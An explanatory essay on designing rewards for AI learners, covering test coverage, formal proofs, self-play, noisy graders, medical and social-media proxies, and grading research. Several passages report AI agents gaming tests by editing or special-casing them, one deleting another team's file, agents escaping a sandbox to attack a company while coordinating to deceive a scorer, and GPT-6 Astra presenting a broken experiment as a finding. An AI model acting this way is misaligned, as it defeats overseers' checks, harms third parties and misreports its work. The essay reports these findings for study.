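Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The designer writes three tests: 2024 is a leap year, 2023 is not, and 2000 is. Here are three programs with their answers for those years and two others.

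| Program | 2024 | 2023 | 2000 | 1900 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Checks only for divisibility by 4 | yes | no | yes | **yes** | yes |
| Answers yes for 2024 and 2000 only | yes | no | yes | no | **no** |

All three programs pass every test, so they earn the same reward for passing. The second contains an ordinary mistake. The third exploits a loophole by memorising the answers, and adding a test for 1900 would not catch it.

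More tests help, but slowly when a mistake is rare. The second program is wrong for three years in every 400. If each test used a random year, the program would pass n tests with probability

(1 − 3/400)ⁿ.

A bug that survives 100 random tests 47% of the time would take 398 tests to catch with 95% probability. Catching a bug that affects a small fraction q of inputs with that probability takes about 3/q random tests, or 3 million for a bug that affects one input in a million. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

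This arithmetic also assumes that the program's author did not fit the code to the tests. An agent that can see the tests and is rewarded for passing them has a reason to fit its code to them.

The simulator is less of a problem. Running a self-contained program shows exactly what it does with a given input, usually within a fraction of a second. Code that depends on networks, other companies' services or human users is harder to simulate, because the designer has to imitate them.

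### How often models game tests

Researchers have measured how often language models cheat on such tasks, but it can be hard to tell a cheat from an honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing collections of programming problems to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions implied that the answer was 2, for instance, a test might accept only 3. The models were told to follow the instructions, so any program that passed had cheated.

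SWE-bench uses real repairs to large software projects. On tasks based on it, GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, the rate was only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the tests and treated them as special cases.

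These figures measure how often a model follows the tests rather than the designer's wishes when the two conflict. The tasks left no honest way to pass, so the figures do not mean that GPT-5 cheated on three-quarters of its ordinary work.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference:

- On short problems with contradictory tests, the loosest instructions led GPT-5 to cheat 92% of the time. Telling it to stop and explain any flawed test cut this to 1%, with no significant effect on its scores on the normal problems.
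- On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting the model hand a faulty task to a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%.
- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for the models tried, but they also solved fewer of the normal tasks.

Hidden tests are harder to game, but they still cover only a sample of possible inputs. The leap-year program that checked only for divisibility by 4 could pass the three tests even if they were hidden.

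The security company Gray Swan published newer figures in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks that they could do honestly, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming tests. For example, one agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using.

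| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's because the tasks are so different. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating even though tests remain imperfect.

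A low rate of cheating in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, offers a way to measure cheating by planting loopholes in tasks that also have honest solutions, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

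Agents may also look for loopholes outside the task. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The test's designers had to leave no loopholes in the rules, the scoring program or the machines it ran on, and the agents found one in the machines.

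### Proving that a program is correct

In formal verification, the programmer writes down a property that the program should have and proves, with a checker such as Lean, that it holds for every permitted input, rather than testing examples. A proof that the leap-year function follows the full rule would cover 1900, 2028 and every other year, so it would rule out both faulty programs.

The property still has to match what the designer wants. Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers, and the property requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The property must also require that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input. An agent rewarded for verified code should not choose the property, since it could pick one that is easy to prove.

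Until recently, formal verification took too much labor for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic described a much larger effort with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, and in some cases had to fix bugs before the properties held.

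One of those proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No number of ordinary tests could establish that. But the proof does not show that the library computes the right answers, or that larger inputs are safe. A reward for such a proof matches the designer's goal if that goal is to exclude memory errors, but it is only a proxy if the goal is good software.

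Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code. That preference is reasonable when someone can state precisely what the code should do, as with sorting, encryption or a compiler. It is harder to apply to a website that should be easy to use.

### Models that set their own problems

People wrote AlphaProof's problems, and a model translated them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a language model invent its own problems. The same model, with one set of weights, proposed and solved them, and Python checked the answers.

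The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system discards programs that fail to run or give different outputs on repeated runs. It then hides one of the three parts. For a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, with the input [3, 9, 4] and the output 4, the solver might have to:

- predict the output from the program and the input
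- find an input that produces 4 (any such list will do)
- write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs

Python can check the first two kinds of answer exactly. The third is only tested, like ordinary code, because the solver's program passes if it matches some pairs it has not seen.

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. If its average success rate on a problem is r, the proposer earns 1 − r, but it earns nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. The proposer earns 0.875 for a problem solved in one attempt out of eight and 0.5 for one solved in four out of eight. It earns the most from problems that the solver rarely solves, although a single result is most informative when the success rate is 50%.

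This stage of training used no human-written problems, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on outside tests of programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a language model by having it play games against itself: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has three cards. The rules provided an exact check of each game's result. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 8.6 percentage points on mathematics tests and 8.4 on general reasoning tests.

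Both systems had an exact reward, but for something other than what the researchers wanted. The rules of Kuhn poker specify exactly what counts as winning, but winning was only a proxy for reasoning well in general. Whether it was a good proxy has to be judged by the gains on outside tests, which later work has made harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a model from the Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

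The main results of *Absolute Zero* and *SPIRAL* also came from Qwen models, so part of their gains may have come from drawing out skills the models already had. *Absolute Zero* also tested its method on a Llama model, which improved by 3.2 points, compared with 10.2 for a Qwen model. A fair test of either method would compare it with random rewards.

Without an exact check, rewards can become less accurate as problems get harder. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues had one model write mathematics problems for another. They had no program to verify the answers, so they treated the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of those answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, though the solver still improved on outside tests. A chess program's opponents also get harder as it learns, but the rules still determine the result of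 every game exactly.

| Check | Chess | Formal proof | Tested code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The rules define a win | The kernel defines a valid proof, but the statement may not say what its author meant | Passing the tests is evidence that the program is correct |
| Rules | Closed | Closed once the designer fixes the axioms, bans unfinished steps and limits time and memory | Open for every input that the tests leave out, and for any test the agent can edit |
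| Simulator | Exact and very fast | Exact, but a timeout leaves the theorem undecided | Exact for self-contained code, approximate for code that depends on people or outside services |
| Graded difficulty | Self-play | Translated problems, chosen by recent success, and variants of hard theorems | Problems that people have collected, or that a model writes and a program checks |

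## Judging tasks whose results are noisy, delayed, gameable or unmeasurable

A proof checker or a set of tests can score a program's work in seconds, but most work can't be scored this way. Doctors may not know for months whether a treatment helped, reviewers disagree about which papers are good, and a sensible-looking measure can rise while what it is meant to track gets worse. Some of these problems only slow learning, but a misleading measure can reward the wrong behavior.

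### A referee who is wrong three times in ten

Suppose a referee records the result of every attempt and gets it wrong with probability e, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If a policy really succeeds with probability p, its recorded success rate is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

The first term counts successes recorded correctly, and the second counts failures recorded as successes. For two policies A and B, the difference between the recorded rates is

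q_A − q_B = (1 − 2e)(p_A − p_B).

With e = 0.3, policies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time appear to succeed 54% and 50% of the time. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference being measured, so for success rates near 50% it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The table applies this factor to the 9,604 games needed to measure a win rate to within one percentage point.

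| Chance of a wrong record | Trials multiplied by | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,604 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 27,000 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 60,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 240,000 |

Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers, gives noisy results. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the reviews carried information, but not much about any single paper.

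The rate at which graders disagree can be used to estimate their error rate e even if nobody knows the right answers. Two graders who err independently disagree with probability d = 2e(1 − e), which makes the multiplier 1/(1 − 2d). A disagreement rate of 25% implies that e is about 0.15 and that the designer needs twice as many trials. Both estimates are probably too low for peer review, because reviewers who share a bias, for example towards fashionable topics, make the same mistakes and so don't disagree about them.

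Using more graders can reduce the number of trials needed. If three independent graders each err 30% of the time, their majority verdict errs 21.6% of the time. The designer then needs about 30,000 trials instead of 60,000, but those trials require 90,000 gradings. The extra grading is worthwhile if each trial takes a week in a laboratory, but not if it takes a few seconds of computing.

Noise like this slows learning but doesn't change how the reward ranks policies, because q rises with p as long as e is below 0.5. That may no longer hold if the error rate depends on what the agent does. Suppose an honest policy succeeds 60% of the time and graders spot all its failures. Another policy succeeds only 50% of the time but writes up its failures so persuasively that graders pass 30% of them. The second policy scores 65%, so training will favour it, and collecting more trials won't correct the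 ranking.

### Ninety days to learn whether a patient lived

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection can damage the organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, which set up the problem rather like a board game. Each patient was an episode, and the program chose a dose of each treatment every four hours. It earned +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

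For a designer who cares only about survival, a reward for patient survival is as faithful as the reward for winning at chess. But a chess program can learn by playing games, while the AI Clinician had only the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients and could not try a dose on anyone.

Komorowski and colleagues built a substitute for a simulator from those records. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, then counted how often patients in each state who received each combination moved to each other state. From these counts they could work backwards from survival or death. Before the end of a patient's record, the value of dose a in state s is

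Q(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

summed over the possible next states s′. P is the estimated chance of reaching s′, V(s′) is the value of the best dose there, and γ = 0.99 slightly discounts later results. The program recommends the dose with the highest Q. With 750 states and 25 combinations there are 18,750 values to estimate, and many of the rarer ones rest on few patients.

On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records from other hospitals, patients were least likely to die when their doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

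This evidence is weaker than it looks, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. In the following invented example, a drug lowers the death rate among both mild and severe cases.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 8 (8%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 368 (36.8%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

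Overall, patients who received the drug died more than twice as often as those who didn't, because most of them were already severely ill, a problem statisticians call confounding. A program that ignored severity would learn to withhold a drug that saves lives. It would also pass the test that the AI Clinician passed, because the patients whose doctors had matched its advice by withholding the drug would have the lowest death rate.

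The AI Clinician took severity into account through the 48 variables that defined its states, including blood pressure and laboratory results. But a doctor at the bedside also notices things that no one records, and any of them that affect both the dose and the patient's chances can distort the comparison. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), whose authors include Komorowski, tells readers of such studies to ask whether the program had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

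The same guidelines also address how much of a large dataset can be used to judge a new policy. Researchers working from old records rely mostly on patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's choice at every step. If doctors agreed with the program 80% of the time, independently at each of 18 four-hour steps, only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients would match throughout, which is about 300 out of 17,083. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) instead examined the doses that the program proposed for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment at all.

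Later work has asked smaller questions. The 2025 OVISS study, by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to decide only when to start vasopressin, a second drug for patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. The rule it learned from 3,608 patients would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice, and at lower doses of norepinephrine. In separate records, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital that other patients had, after adjustment for other differences. One decision is much easier to check than 18 in a row, but the adjustment still covers only what the records contain. The result is a good reason to run a trial, which is still needed.

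A trial that assigns treatment at random removes confounding, because how sick patients are doesn't affect which treatment they get, but it is slow. If about a quarter of patients die, measuring the difference between two policies to within two percentage points takes about 3,600 patients in each group. The 90-day wait is the smaller part of the problem, since a hospital system can follow thousands of patients at once. A backgammon program can replay the same position thousands of times in a rollout to compare moves, but a hospital can't return a patient to an earlier state and try the other dose.

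### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

We can avoid the wait by rewarding something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure after four hours. Cardiologists in the 1980s took a similar approach when they prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in heart-attack survivors, because survivors who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the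 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

The measurement was sound, since the extra beats did predict death and the drugs did suppress them. But suppressing the beats did not remove the danger they signaled, and the drugs appear to have caused fatal heart rhythms of their own. A program rewarded for regular heartbeats would have ranked the drugs above the placebo, even though the placebo was better for what patients wanted, which was to survive.

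A proxy therefore has to predict the result even after someone deliberately changes the proxy, not just in existing records. Blood pressure does this for several kinds of drug, because randomised trials have shown that drugs which lower it also prevent strokes. Such trials still have to measure the slow result, but once they have done so for a type of treatment, the designer can use the fast proxy to judge variations on it. How much the variations can differ before the proxy stops working is a matter of judgement, and a learner that searches widely will tend to move far from the treatments that were tested.

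### Counting replies as approval

Unlike a hospital, a social media company sees its results within seconds and in enormous quantities, because users constantly click, reply and share. But clicks are only a proxy for what the company would like to know, which is whether users are glad to have seen a post.

Code that Twitter released in 2023 shows how one such proxy worked. A network predicted how likely a user was to respond to a post in various ways, and the program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. It scores 0.05 + 0.027, or about 0.08. An insulting political post might have a 2% chance of a like but also a 2% chance of a reply, since people like to answer back. Even if one reader in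 5,000 reports it, it scores 0.01 + 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.21, so the program ranks it well above the photo.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how this kind of ranking affected real users. In February 2023, several hundred participants installed a browser extension that collected the posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. They then answered questions about each post without having to rely on memory.

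Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological set. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Participants said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across posts of all kinds, so engagement was a passable guide to what they wanted overall but a bad one for politics.

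Replies were a flawed proxy even without deception by users or the algorithm, because a delighted reader and a furious one could send the same reply. People who write posts can also learn which kind gets attention, which makes the proxy worse over time. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos on a cruder case, the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in less than a day in 2016. According to Domingos, Tay had learned that racist insults were the best way to engage people.

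Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their politics. Stated preferences are also a proxy, since people may name what they think they ought to read. They are probably a better proxy than engagement here, but collecting them requires a survey, which engagement data does not.

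### Grading research by hand

For some work, it isn't even clear what a proxy should measure. A good research project asks a worthwhile question, uses suitable evidence and draws a conclusion that the evidence supports. Experts can often recognise a good project, but nobody has written a rule that a computer can apply to do the same.

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to achieve. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

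Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work. A score can mislead. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A grader could give credit for running the experiment and reporting a finding, even though the result was worthless.

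*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the evaluation round Epoch AI published in November 2026 met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The automatically scored tests therefore did not show a large difference that people could see. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using models as graders.

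In a harder test with stricter graders, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented processors. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made poor decisions about what to try. One had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that a machine had written them, and newer models have since come out. However, the verdicts were far from borderline.

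Judging research early can also give the wrong answer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. After experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the projects based on the researchers' ideas. The ratings of the ideas were a proxy for the ratings of the finished projects, just as regular heartbeats were a proxy for survival.

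Some parts of research have a measurable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a technique for training models, and the improvement it produces is compared with that from a technique people had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the published technique's improvement. Scoring doesn't require a panel of experts, but the test applies only to research whose whole purpose is to raise a number.

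### What to reward instead

When a designer can't get an exact, fast result, the simplest option is to keep the real result and accept slow learning. Every other option needs an argument that its reward still matches the real goal. Keeping the real result suits high-stakes decisions with few options, such as whether to adopt a drug meant to save lives, but not a learner that needs millions of attempts. A sensible compromise is to have the learner find promising policies in old records, then test one or two of them in a randomised trial.

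Rewarding a proxy makes sense when it is easy to measure, when trials have shown that changing it changes the real result, and when someone keeps checking the real result during training. A program can also learn to predict a proxy without being rewarded for it, as KataGo did with ownership of the board. For example, a program for treating sepsis could learn to predict blood pressure while its reward depended only on survival. This would give it more to learn from each patient without rewarding it for improving blood pressure at the patient's expense, though it would not remove confounding.

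The designer can instead learn a reward from people's judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward r so that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define. The method works best on such tasks, because the judges don't have to explain what they are looking for.

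Its weakness is that the learned reward is accurate only for behaviour like that in the comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a program pushes beyond that. They let one large reward model stand in for the human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its verdicts. Then they generated n answers to a question and kept the one that a small model scored highest. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed the curve

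d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the program's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score rises from 0.83 for the best of 10 answers to 1.00 for the best of about 150, then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.38 for the best of a million, even though that last answer gets the small model's highest rating. In chess, choosing the policy that actually wins most often never makes the program worse at winning. With a learned reward, the designer has to know when to stop optimising, or collect fresh judgements as the program's behaviour changes.

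People can inspect written criteria and argue about them. Epoch AI's rubric could in principle serve as a reward, with a model as the grader, but the designer would have to be careful about partial credit. A report that meets nine out of ten requirements scores 90%, yet it is useless if the one it fails is that its conclusion follows from its data. Making that requirement compulsory would help if the grader can check whether a report meets it.

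Whether models can grade research is an open question. The reviewing program that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. They point out that a reliable grader could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the program might simply reject everything, which would make it useless as a reward. An automatic reviewer from Stanford recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". An agent trained against it would have a strong incentive to exploit its flaws.

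The last option is to narrow the task until it has an exact score. For example, "do good AI research" can be narrowed to "make this small network reach a given accuracy in less time". Agents have already beaten human experts at tasks like this. Narrowing restores most of the advantages of a board game, but whoever picks the task then has the hard job of judging whether a better score would be useful. If we learn nothing about large networks from speeding up a small one, the agent will have optimised something no one needed. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores.

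Sometimes a useful task is already narrow enough. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### Two forecasts about learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for extending its method beyond games in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models trained on human text and human ratings will struggle to go beyond what people already know. A rater who judges a plan before anyone tries it can reward only plans the rater understands. AlphaZero did not have this limit because its reward came from the result of the game under the rules, and some of its best moves surprised grandmasters.

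Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to be "grounded" in the world, meaning that they come from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. An agent that helps someone get fitter could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and a language tutor could learn from exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after eating it instead of rating the recipe. CAST supports their argument, because cardiologists had judged the drugs by how they ought to work and were proved wrong when deaths were counted.

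A grounded measurement can still be a proxy, as the count of irregular heartbeats was in CAST. Heart rate and exam results are proxies in the same way. Silver and Sutton anticipate this problem. They propose a reward that combines many measurements and that the user's feedback continually adjusts, so that an agent which improved someone's step count by ruining their sleep would soon be corrected. That should catch mistakes that the user notices within days. It would not have caught the heart drugs, whose victims felt nothing wrong until it was too late, and it gives the agent a reason to please the user even when that does not help them. Grounding a reward also does not provide a simulator, so agents would have to learn from long streams of real experience in real time.

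Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience. The company chose Google Cloud as its computing provider in June 2026, when it had no product, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful about how far success on checkable tasks will spread. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of progress to depend heavily on institutions. For example, AI might find drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years, and they want researchers to work on speeding up testing.

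Their main evidence about research is the pair of rejected papers, which came from a test that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run. Others have noticed the same pattern. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. It also reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggested agents may do well on one programming benchmark partly because companies already train on similar tasks. If so, the gap is what one would expect from training on exact rewards where they exist.

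But a gap can widen while both sides improve, and agents are improving fast at work that people grade by hand. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and people compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share that matched or beat the professional rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. About five projects in six still fall below the standard a client would accept.

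The two forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because Silver and Sutton describe what agents could learn if they trained on consequences, whereas Kapoor and colleagues describe what today's agents can do. A fair test would be to train an agent on measured consequences in one field, then have experts grade its work in another field where it had no score to optimise. Large gains in the second field would favour Silver and Sutton. If the agent improved only in the first, designers would have to build a separate faithful reward for each new kind of work.
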